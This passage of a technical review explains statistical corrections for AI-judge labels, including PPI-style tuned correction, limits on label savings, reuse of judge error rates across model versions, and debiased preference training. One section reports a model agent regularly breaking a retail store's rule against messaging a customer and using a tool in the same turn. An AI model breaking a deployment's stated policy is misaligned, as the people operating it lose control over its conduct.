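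Chen and colleagues interpret this λ as the share of good answers among those the judge passes (87.5%) minus the share among those it fails (25%). If the trusted set contains one passed answer too many in place of a failed one, it will contain 0.625 too many good answers on average, so the correction should remove 0.625. Residual correction removes 1, and Rogan–Gladen removes 1.67. The table shows how much worse these larger corrections do with 10,000 judge labels, a number that puts the best λ slightly below 0.625.

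| Method | λ | Margin of error | Equivalent number of trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 0 | 6.4 points | 200 |
| Tuned correction | 0.61 | 5.1 points | 316 |
| Residual correction | 1 | 5.6 points | 257 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 8.3 points | 116 |

Running the judge on a million more answers would raise the figure only from 316 to 320. A larger gain requires a judge whose labels correlate better with the truth.

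| Correlation ρ | Share of trusted labels saved (ρ²) | Work done by 200 trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9% | 220 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 267 |
| 0.61 | 37.5% | 320 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 400 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 556 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 1,053 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 2,051 |

In practice, the developer must estimate λ, the weight on the judge's labels, from the trusted set. With enough trusted labels, the tuned correction is at least as precise as using those labels alone, because λ will be near zero if the judge is uninformative. *PPI++* applies the same weighting to loss functions. The variance has a similar lower limit when developers train a reward model on a corrected loss.

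### Agreement and correlation

Developers usually report how often a judge agrees with experts, but a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that the judge will save any trusted labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% and still have zero correlation with the truth. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good, and a judge passes 90% of answers at random. It agrees with the experts 82% of the time, and its pass rate is exactly right, but it saves no labels. To find out that the judge is unbiased, the developer has to measure the gap between its verdicts and the experts', which here takes at least as many trusted labels as measuring the share of good answers directly.

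Youden's J is a better guide. If θ is the true share of good answers and J is positive, ρ² must lie between 4θ(1 − θ)J² and J. For the judge in the example, this range is 0.30 to 0.60. The judges that Dorner and colleagues tested were much closer to the lower end. The lower end falls when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad, so a judge with a fairly high J may save few labels when failures are rare.

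### The factor-of-two limit

A judge is most useful for grading a new model, but a new model may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this case, no debiasing method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

One part of the proof shows that no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance than the tuned correction when the labels are pass-or-fail, the trusted set is random, and the method uses only the labels, not the content of the answers. This is because the tuned correction exactly attains the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. Under these conditions, the saving from any unbiased method therefore cannot exceed ρ².

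The other part shows that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. Dorner and colleagues fix the two accuracies and vary how the judge's mistakes divide between good and bad answers. The correlation is strongest when the judge either passes every bad answer or catches every one. ρ² is at most 1/9 in the first case and can approach 1/2 in the second, where all the judge's mistakes are false alarms.

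An example shows where the one half comes from. Suppose a model gives 950 good answers out of 1,000, and the judge flags all 50 bad answers but also wrongly flags 50 good ones. Half of the 100 flagged answers are then bad, and every unflagged answer is good. Before the judge's verdict, the variance per answer is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Afterwards, a tenth of the answers have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, which averages 0.025. The verdict therefore removes 47% of the variance, so 200 trusted labels give the same precision as 380 would without the judge. As the two equal error rates shrink towards zero, the share removed approaches one half. If the judge made more mistakes than the model, most flagged answers would be good and the flags would be less informative.

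A judge that shares the model's mistakes saves far fewer trusted labels. Suppose the model answers a set of yes-or-no questions and gets right every one that the judge would, plus a few more. The judge approves all of the model's wrong answers and rejects only correct ones. With this judge, 200 trusted labels are at most as useful as 225 without it.

Without a correction, such a judge would rank models backwards. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a model that gets those 80 and 5 others right will match the judge's answers on 95 questions. A better model that gets 90 right will match them on only 90.

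### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues measured smaller savings than the limit allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used leading models of 2024 as judges and treated each judge's own answers as the answer key. These judges cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half only when they graded Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. The saving was often well below half, especially on MMLU. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot responses, GPT-4's verdicts came close to halving the number of labels needed for some models but never did so. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the saving stayed below half even when the strongest model graded the weakest.

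Chen and colleagues tested more recent models on votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For each rival, they used a random tenth of the votes (41 to 49 votes) as the trusted set. The table gives the average width of the 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
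|---|---|
| Tuned correction | 27 to 30 points |
| Residual correction | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

The tuned correction is clearly the best of the three, and its intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. But a standard interval computed from 41 to 49 votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges do not seem to have saved any labels here. Their estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, which implies a ρ² of about 0.02 to 0.22. Even at the top of that range, 41 votes combined with a judge's labels would be only about as precise as 53 votes alone. Both judges had a J of 0.14 when the rival was Qwen3-235B, so using a newer judge did not guarantee a larger saving.

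The methods ranked in the same order in simulations with 20 to 200 trusted labels and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 60 and 80%. The tuned intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those from residual correction. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones. Chen and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood, which fits the true rate and both of the judge's error rates to all the data at once, does as well as the tuned correction in large samples, but no better.

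### Stronger judges and graded scores

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more than half of the labels. If the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the trusted labels can be as useful as at most 2/ε times as many labels without the judge. A tenfold gain therefore requires a judge with at most a fifth of the model's error rate. This may be realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when there is plenty of data to train a specialised grader, or when the model under test is small and cheap. However, a better judge doesn't ensure a large gain. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 16% of answers and the model on 30%, which allows a gain of up to 3.75, but the actual gain is 1.6.

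A judge can also report a probability instead of a verdict, so that a doubtful pass counts for less than a confident one. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU, using the probability that Llama-3.1-405B assigned to each of the other models' answers. The savings increased for every model tested, slightly exceeding twofold for Llama-3-70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge, but staying below twofold for Claude 3.5, which is more accurate. They prove that the limit still applies to the tuned correction with graded scores, once the definition of the judge's accuracy allows for probabilities. Graded scores therefore help a developer get closer to the limit, but not past it if the judge is weaker than the model.

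Graded scores also need a more flexible correction. A single λ gives every step on the judge's scale equal weight, although moving from 4 to 5 may reflect a much larger difference in quality than moving from 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues instead use the trusted set to estimate the average true quality of items at each grade. In simulations with unequal steps, this gave narrower intervals than a single λ, and both methods were valid.

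The limit applies to the judge's average accuracy, so there may be exceptions on topics where a judge that is weaker than the model overall is stronger. Such exceptions seem to be rare. When Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects and had GPT-4 grade two stronger models, the gain stayed below twofold in every subject. Even when the judge was the stronger model, the gain exceeded twofold in only 6 of the 57 subjects with Claude grading GPT-4, and in only 1 with Llama-3.1-405B grading GPT-4.

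### Choosing which answers to label

If the trusted set is chosen at random, many expert verdicts go to answers that the judge grades correctly. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows how to concentrate those verdicts on answers the judge is likely to get wrong. Each answer gets its own chance π of receiving a trusted label, and dividing each observed gap by π keeps the estimate unbiased, as it did for the hand-labelled posts.

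For a fixed amount of labelling, the variance of the estimate is lowest when each item's chance π of getting a trusted label is proportional to e, the judge's typical error on that item (the root mean square of the gap between its label and the trusted one). Each item adds e²/π to the variance, and raising π slightly reduces this by e²/π² per unit of labelling effort. If the reduction were larger for one item than for another, moving effort to the first would improve the estimate. The reductions are therefore equal at the optimum, which makes π proportional to e.

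For pass-or-fail labels, e² is the judge's error rate, so π should be proportional to the square root of that rate. Suppose the 10,000 answers consist of 8,000 short ones, on which the judge is wrong 4% of the time, and 2,000 long ones, on which it is wrong 36% of the time. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, so a long answer should be three times as likely to receive a label as a short one.

| How the developer spreads 200 labels | Short answers | Long answers | Equivalent number of random labels |
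|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| In proportion to the typical error | 114 | 86 | 265 |
| In proportion to the error rate | 62 | 138 | 200 |

Labelling long answers nine times as often as short ones, in proportion to the error rate, makes the estimate no more precise than random selection would, because the few labels on short answers then carry very large weights.

The gain from choosing which answers get trusted labels also depends on how much the judge's error rate varies between kinds of answer. If the rate were the same for every kind, choosing at random would already be best. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) identifies this variation as one of three factors that determine whether selective labelling is worthwhile, along with the size of the judge's overall error and the variance of the trusted labels.

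The developer has to predict the judge's errors. Zrnic and Candès train a second model on earlier labelled data to predict the size of the error or, for pass-or-fail labels, use the judge's stated probability. Relying on the judge's confidence is risky because the judge can be systematically biased. The 2026 judges often changed their verdicts when an answer gained an invented citation. If they are confident in such mistakes, the rule will rarely send those answers to an expert.

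The resulting estimate would still be right on average, but a single label could distort it. Suppose the judge confidently misgrades one of 10,000 answers, and that answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection. If the developer happens to label it, the mistake counts as 1,000 mistakes and moves the estimate by 10 points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the rule with random selection. With an equal mix and 200 labels, every answer has at least a 1% chance of selection, so no single label can move the estimate by more than about 1 point. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) sets the mix by estimating how well the uncertainty scores predict actual errors, and relies more on random selection when the scores predict errors poorly.

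In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and protein research, Zrnic and Candès found that selective labelling could save more than 80% of the labels a conventional estimate would need. That saving comes from both using predictions and choosing which items to label. The predictions in those fields may be much better than an AI judge's verdicts on a model as capable as itself.

Before collecting many labels for a correction, a developer may want to know whether the judge is worth using. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects items for people to label in order to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human ratings. The method draws 20 random subsets and measures how well the judge's scores agree with those of other AI judges in each one. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value in the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, the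 method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. However, the estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, and the method works only if a subset with typical agreement among AI judges also has typical agreement between the judge and people.

### When earlier votes decide the next comparison

Sites that rank AI models by human votes often choose each comparison based on earlier results, such as by showing the leading models more often. They still have too few votes for many purposes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that in October 2026, the data for Arena's mathematics leaderboard were compatible with its top model having any rank from 1 to 29.

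An AI judge could add information, but the standard correction assumes that the trusted labels are a random sample. A ranking usually gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. If those scores do not fit people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs appear most often. Changing how pairs are selected can then change the ranking even if preferences stay the same, and collecting more votes will not fix this.

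Sargent and colleagues divide each vote's contribution by the chance that the site would show its pair of models, given the earlier votes. They also tune the weight on the judge's predictions. In simulations, they ranked ten models using 10,000 votes and a judge's predictions for 30,000 further prompts. A reward model stood in for the human voters. The site chose each pair from the five models leading at the time in nine cases out of ten, and at random otherwise.

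For at least one of the 45 differences between the models' scores, the standard tuned correction gave a 90% interval that never contained the true value. With the weighted version, every interval contained the true value at least 88% of the time. Under four different selection rules, adding the judge reduced the mean squared error by 30 to 36% compared with weighted votes alone, so 10,000 votes with the judge were about as accurate as roughly 14,000 to 16,000 without it.

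The judge can also reduce costs. In a second simulation, the site was set to favor comparisons between the two cheapest of four models, while keeping a minimum chance of showing every pair. The more accurate the judge, the lower this minimum could be without making the ranking less precise. A judge that knew the true probability of every preference cut costs by 53%, an uninformative judge saved almost nothing, and a judge halfway between the two cut costs by 14%.

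The minimum cannot fall to zero, because no judge can fully predict how people's votes vary. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing a pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, where quadrupling the votes halves the error.

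## Comparing two AI models with shared trusted labels

Developers often want to know whether a new model is better than the one it would replace. They may already know the AI judge's sensitivity and specificity from trusted labels for the old model's answers. Reusing those rates for the new model would avoid doubling the labelling cost. Lee and colleagues expect developers to collect trusted labels in advance and keep the same set as new outputs arrive. With reused rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula is valid only if the judge errs at the same rates on both models' answers. Fiedler tested what happens when the rates differ.

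### A reversed result in biology

Fiedler compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU benchmark. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each response with its final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the trusted labels. In biology, a random third of the questions (239) formed the trusted set and the other 478 formed the test set. Qwen represented an existing model with trusted labels, and Gemma 3 represented a challenger without any.

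The table gives the results with Mistral Large as judge. The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the gaps don't always exactly equal the difference between the two accuracies.

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
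| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned correction (PPI++), separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma 3's. It also passed 61% of Qwen's incorrect responses and 65% of Gemma 3's. Youden's J was therefore 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. At the judge's error rates for Qwen, a model that got everything wrong would have a pass rate of 61%, and a perfect model would have 99%. Gemma 3's pass rate of 69.9% is about a quarter of the way between them, so the formula gave an accuracy of 24% for Gemma 3.

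Gemma 4 31B, the other judge, produced the same reversal, with a gap of −21.8 points after shared correction. It too passed 75% of Gemma 3's correct responses, which suggests that something about those responses caused the problem. Fiedler doesn't identify a cause. Gemma 3 may often have reached the right letter through reasoning that the judges found insufficient, and the answer key would still mark those responses correct because it checks only the letter.

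The tuned correction got the sign right with the same total number of labels because Fiedler labelled both models' responses on half of the trusted questions. Its estimate was still 10 points too high. With both models labelled on all 239 questions, the estimate was +14.2 points, and the interval (9.0 to 19.5) again missed the true gap. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no estimator is reliable when J is so low, but most of the error seems to come from the random split. The published error rates correspond to 193 correct answers for Gemma 3 and 163 for Qwen on the trusted questions, a gap of 12.6 points, so the trusted labels alone would have overestimated the true gap by almost as much.

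### Why sharing magnifies the judge's errors

Call the new model A and the labelled model B. If the judge has the same error rates on both, each model's pass rate is p = θJ + (1 − q0), where θ is its true accuracy and q0 the judge's specificity. Subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

p_A − p_B = J(θ_A − θ_B)

The tuned correction can give a weak judge a small weight λ, but only if the trusted answers come from the model under test. When they come from model B, the estimate for model A averages

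θ_B + λ(p_A − p_B) = θ_B + λJ(θ_A − θ_B)

This equals θ_A only if λ is 1/J, the weight in the Rogan–Gladen formula, which increases as the judge gets worse. A smaller weight would understate the gap between the models, and a weight of zero would make the estimated gap zero. Fiedler shows that any other method that recovers the gap from shared labels needs the same weight.

Now suppose the judge's error rates differ between the models. Let Δq1 be its sensitivity on A's answers minus its sensitivity on B's, and Δq0 the same difference in specificity. These differences change A's pass rate, and the formula mistakes the change for a difference in quality:

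bias = [θ_A × Δq1 − (1 − θ_A) × Δq0] / J_B

In biology, the judge's different treatment of Gemma 3 lowered its pass rate by about 17 points. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives a bias of about −46 points in Gemma 3's estimated accuracy. The actual error was about −52 points, and chance errors in the trusted set probably account for the difference.

For the gap between two models, specificity cancels out of the formula, leaving the raw gap divided by J. A raw gap of −12.7 with a J of 0.38 becomes about −33. Dividing by a positive J below 1 enlarges the gap without changing its sign, so if the raw verdicts favour the wrong model, shared correction will favour it by more. Allowing for uncertainty in J widens the interval only slightly. In mathematics, dividing the raw interval by J gives −15.1 to −3.1, and the published interval, which includes that uncertainty, is −15.6 to −3.0. The extra uncertainty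 grows with the raw gap, so it is smallest when the models appear closest.

### Checking whether error rates match

Fiedler proposes two diagnostics. The first is J for each model, because a low J makes any corrected estimate less stable. The second is ΔJ, the difference between the two values. If its interval excludes zero, the developer shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. In biology, both diagnostics showed clear problems, with a ΔJ of −0.29 and an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. *Balanced Accuracy* also recommends J, for choosing between judges, but Fiedler notes that the paper's analysis relies on similar stability across models.

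The other three subjects passed the second check because their intervals for ΔJ included zero. The table shows Mistral Large's results for all four subjects, with gaps in percentage points.

| Subject | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen | True gap | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Tuned correction, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
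| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |

In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate, but shared correction placed Gemma 3 behind with high confidence. In engineering, it placed Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points, with an interval from 12.2 to 31.9. In law, the raw gap was almost exactly right, but only because the judge overrated both models by about 39 points.

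ΔJ can miss the problem partly because it adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity together, while the bias depends on each separately. If sensitivity is 10 points higher on the new model and specificity 10 points lower, ΔJ is zero, but the judge passes 10 points more of both the good and the bad answers from the new model. Engineering was close to this pattern, with specificity 16 points lower for Gemma 3 and sensitivity 5.5 points higher. By the bias formula, these differences overstate Gemma 3's accuracy by about 26 points. The interval for the specificity difference, taken by itself, excluded zero, as did the interval for the sensitivity difference in mathematics. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates alongside J, and comparing them between models would have revealed the problem in both subjects.

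That check would not have exposed every case. With Gemma 4 31B judging mathematics, J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, and none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Shared correction still gave a gap of −5.7 points, with an interval from −10.6 to −1.0. When two models are nearly tied, even a mismatch too small to detect can determine which one appears better.

Fiedler's simulations vary J and ΔJ separately. Both sets use a true gap of 5 points and a judge whose sensitivity equals its specificity. In the first set, ΔJ stays at 0.05 while J varies. Shared correction's 95% intervals contain the true gap too rarely even at moderate J, and more rarely still as J falls. In the second set, J is 0.3 for one model and ΔJ increases from zero. By the time ΔJ reaches 0.3, shared correction has a larger bias and worse coverage than the raw verdicts. The tuned correction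 with separate labels performs well in both sets. These simulations are a fairly easy test, because a judge that improves equally on good and bad answers passes more good answers and fewer bad ones, and these changes partly cancel in the pass rate.

Both diagnostics require trusted labels on the new model's answers, which sharing is supposed to make unnecessary. Those labels are more useful for estimating the new model's accuracy directly. At the error rates Mistral Large showed in mathematics, 430 labels on Gemma 3's answers would measure its accuracy to within 4.2 points, but the bias of the shared correction only to within about 7. Fiedler suggests that developers who have established stability for a judge and a set of models can share labels in later evaluations of that set, but a new model still needs its own check.

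Fiedler presents the diagnostics as warnings, not as proof that a comparison is sound, and they offer no remedy when the judge is poor. The study covers only pass-or-fail verdicts on one benchmark. Separate labels can also mislead if a model's trusted answers differ from its later answers, and neither diagnostic would detect this.

### Correcting successive versions with one old trusted set

A developer who labels one version of a model and reuses the judge's error rates for the next is in the same position as Fiedler's developer. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured the consequences of this reuse for coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software. The study covers 20 pairs of successive public versions, such as the same agent software running GPT-5 and then GPT-5.1. Each version attempted 250 real software issues, and the trusted labels came from the projects' own tests.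 Three judges (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) saw only the issue and the proposed fix.

Reusing the old version's error rates increased the average error in the estimated gap from 3.8 to 19.5 points. It did worse than the raw verdicts in 59 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair. Part of the increase is random error, since the judges' median J was only 0.19 to 0.38. But in simulations where the judge's error rates did not depend on the agent, reuse multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. For a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, whose data were incomplete, the average error rose much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

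Shared correction does the most damage when the versions are close. If J is 0.6 and the judge passes the new version's answers 3 points too often, shared correction overstates the improvement by 5 points, whatever its true size. A true improvement of 2 points then appears as 4.2 points in the raw verdicts and 7 points after shared correction. The raw verdicts shrink real differences, so shared correction becomes more accurate than they are once the true improvement exceeds 20 points, but few upgrades are that large.

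The errors also tended to favour newer versions. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half, and J fell as the agents became more capable. Error rates measured on an older version will therefore tend to exaggerate progress, because they understate how often judges accept the new version's failures. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, though on the same 250 issues. The tests may have wrongly failed some good fixes. A separate AI reviewer disputed 23% of the failures that most judges had accepted, but it did not dispute stronger agents' failures more often.

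A new version of a model can also behave differently in a way that the judge penalises. In another of Li's datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion rate on retail customer-service tasks was 9 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, as measured by the final state of the store's database. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts instead put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. Claude regularly sent the customer a message and used a tool in the same turn, which the store's policy forbids but the database check does not detect. The judge cited this rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations, and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. Error rates measured on GPT-4o would not have revealed the problem. Rerunning the judge on an old trusted set would not have revealed it either, because that can detect a change in the judge but not a new kind of answer.

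A judge that ranks agents well overall can still be unreliable when comparing two similar versions. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested 25 agents and found a correlation of 0.94 between the judge's ranking and a ranking by verified task success. Yet the judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, compared with under 1% of pairs further apart. A recalibration based on some of the data did not generalize to the rest, and they advise a new audit whenever an agent's configuration changes.

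Li recommends choosing tasks at random, getting trusted labels for both versions on each task, and applying the tuned correction to the difference. This method is valid however the judge's errors change, but using the judge saves few labels. With 80 tasks, the judge reduced the average width of the interval only from 14.9 to 14.2 points. Two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge can help only by identifying the few on which they differ.

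Comparing two versions can require trusted labels on more tasks than the benchmark contains. Suppose the versions get different results on a quarter of tasks and their true success rates differ by 5 percentage points. Li calculates that an 80% chance of detecting that difference on future tasks requires about 778 tasks with trusted labels for both versions. A judge as informative as the typical one in Li's data on web agents would reduce this to about 613, still more than the 500 tasks in the full coding benchmark.

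## Correcting AI preference labels in direct preference optimisation

Each correction so far has produced a number, such as a pass rate or the gap between two models. A developer who trains a policy on an AI judge's preferences has to correct the loss instead, which is the quantity that training reduces and measures how badly the policy fits the recorded preferences. Residual correction applies to the loss too, because the loss is an average over comparisons. In February 2026, two groups published nearly the same corrected loss, one for language models and the other for image generators, both building on direct preference optimisation (DPO).

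### Training without a reward model

The standard procedure fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two steps. They start from the ideal outcome of that procedure, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward). Solving for the reward gives

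reward = (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

(Papers on DPO usually write β for the inverse of this quantity, the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.) Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when they are compared. If π is the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy, the reward gap between answers A and B is

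h = (1/β) × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that raters choose A with probability σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^−h). The DPO loss for one comparison is the negative log of the probability this formula gives to the recorded choice. DPO therefore uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model.

Each training step on a recorded choice of A pushes h up in proportion to 1 − σ(h), so the push is large if the policy favoured B and small if it already favoured A. A choice of B pushes h down in proportion to σ(h). The pushes balance when σ(h) equals the share of labels that favour A. If people choose A 73% of the time but an AI judge chooses it 43% of the time, training on the judge's labels moves σ(h) towards 0.43, and the policy learns the judge's preference instead of people's.

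### The corrected loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, call their version debiased DPO. It needs a large set of pairs with AI labels and a trusted set of pairs with both AI and human labels. The developer minimises

average loss on the AI labels − weighted average over the trusted set of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

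In the pair from the beginning, A is short and correct and B is longer and less accurate. Suppose the developer has 1,000 AI labels on pairs like this and 100 trusted pairs, all with a weight of 1. At the start of training, h is 0, so the policy predicts that raters choose A half the time.

| Part of the loss | Labels favouring A | Push on h |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels | 43% | 0.43 − 0.50 = −0.07 |
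| Correction from the trusted set | 73% of human labels, 43% of AI labels | 0.73 − 0.43 = +0.30 |
| Total | | +0.23 |

With a step size of 1, plain DPO moves h to −0.07, towards the worse answer, while debiased DPO moves it to +0.23. After many steps, h settles near −0.3 with plain DPO and near the true reward gap of 1 with debiased DPO.

When the judge and the human agree on a trusted pair, the two losses are identical and the pair adds nothing to the correction. When the judge chose B and the human chose A, the difference between the losses is log σ(h) − log σ(−h), which equals h. Subtracting this difference pushes h up with a constant gradient of magnitude 1, whereas the gradient in ordinary DPO shrinks as the policy learns the preference. A policy flexible enough to memorise individual pairs could therefore reduce the loss without limit by favouring the human's choice ever more strongly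 on those few pairs. In the example, the AI labels on similar pairs prevent this.

*DeDPO*, the image paper by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), describes the same effect as an amplified label. If a quarter of the pairs have human labels and the judge gives a 0 to a pair that a human labelled 1, the corrected loss uses a label of 4 for that pair. Like the corrected values for hand-labelled posts, these labels are right on average but wrong individually. Pham and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the true loss on average, however inaccurate the AI labels are. They also warn against training the judge on the same human labels, because it would learn to reproduce them. The measured gaps between the AI and human labels would then shrink towards zero, and the correction would disappear.

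Debiased DPO uses density ratios as weights, which matter when the trusted responses and the AI-labelled responses came from different models. If the model behind the AI-labelled data is twice as likely as the other model to produce each response in a pair, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. The weights adjust only for differences in the responses, so the two datasets still need similar prompts.

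### What the error bound implies for trusted labels

Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best achievable. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the density ratios)

Here N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, n the number of trusted pairs, ν the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and v a measure of how flexible the policy is.

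The first term reflects random error in the AI labels, and a developer can halve it by collecting four times as many AI labels. The second comes from the trusted set, and halving it takes either four times as many trusted labels or a judge that disagrees with people a quarter as often. Collecting more labels of either kind does not directly reduce the third term. It is zero if the trusted responses came from the same model as the rest, or if the developer knows exactly how likely each model was to produce them.

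The first two terms are equal when n = νN. With 10,000 AI labels, that means 4,000 trusted labels at a disagreement rate of 40%, or 500 at a rate of 5%. With fewer trusted labels, the size of the trusted set is the main limit, and extra AI labels help little. The disagreement rate cannot fall to zero, because people are inconsistent. If 73% of them prefer A, a judge that always picks A still disagrees with 27% of the human labels.

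At the start of training, even with unlimited AI labels, the corrected push on h is less noisy than the push from trusted labels alone only if the disagreement rate ν is below roughly 25%. A human label pushes h by 0.5 in one direction or the other, so its variance is about 0.25. The correction pushes h by 1 on the pairs where the labels disagree and by nothing elsewhere, so its variance is about ν. At a disagreement rate of 40%, 1,000 trusted labels with the correction are therefore about as informative as 625 without it. The bound seems to imply a gain at any disagreement rate, since the error from trusted labels alone would be about √(v/n) and ν is below 1, but its hidden constants make this unreliable.

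Giving the AI labels less weight would reduce this noise without adding bias, as in the tuned correction for pass rates. But *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that every unbiased version still has variance proportional to 1/n unless the AI and human labels are perfectly correlated in their effect on training.

The theorem can't be used to set a label budget either. It assumes that the starting policy gives every response at least some minimum probability, and the bound grows as that minimum shrinks. The minimum can be tiny, because a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 1 in 10^30. The bound is still useful for showing which quantities matter and how they trade off.

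### DIPO and double robustness

DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a single score and so can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Identity preference optimisation avoids this problem by directly maximising the probability that people prefer the new policy's response to the starting policy's. Xia and colleagues correct this method too, and call the result DIPO. Each training step has four parts.

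1. The current policy and the starting policy both answer a sample of prompts.
2. The AI judge compares the answers, which gives an estimated win rate for the current policy.
3. The developer measures the judge's errors on the trusted pairs, weights them to match the answers that the two policies now produce, and subtracts the weighted average from the win rate.
4. The policy moves in the direction that raises the corrected win rate, less a penalty for straying from the starting policy.

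Suppose the judge overrates the current policy's padded answers by 20 percentage points and judges its other answers correctly. Padded answers make up 60% of the policy's output but 20% of the trusted set. The judge then overstates the win rate by 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. The correct weight for padded answers is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, and with it the correction removes 0.2 × 3 × 20, or all 12 points. If the developer underestimates the weight by a fifth, using 2.4, the correction removes 9.6 points and leaves a bias of 2.4 points. If the judge had overrated padded answers by 10 points, the same mistake would leave a bias of 1.2 points.

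The remaining bias is the product of the judge's error and the error in the weights, so it is zero if either error is zero. Statisticians call this double robustness. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) brought the idea to preference training from medical statistics. Researchers there estimate a treatment's effect using one model of who receives the treatment and another of how patients fare, and only one of the models has to be right. The benefit is greatest when both are roughly right, because the product of two small errors is very small.

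The third term in the bound for debiased DPO is also a product, but one of its factors is √ν, which cannot reach zero while people are inconsistent. DIPO's bound instead uses the error in the judge's preference probabilities. If people prefer A 73% of the time, a judge that gives A a 73% chance of winning has zero error in its probabilities, even though its individual verdicts often differ from people's.

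Double robustness doesn't reduce the need for trusted labels, because DIPO's bound contains a term proportional to 1/√n that a better judge does not shrink. Xia and colleagues also prove that DIPO's win-rate estimate is as precise as any estimate can be, but only if the judge's probabilities converge on people's as the data grow, which rules out a judge with a lasting bias. DIPO is also slower, because the policy must generate new answers throughout training, and its weights can become extreme as the policy moves away from the trusted responses.

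### Results with flipped labels

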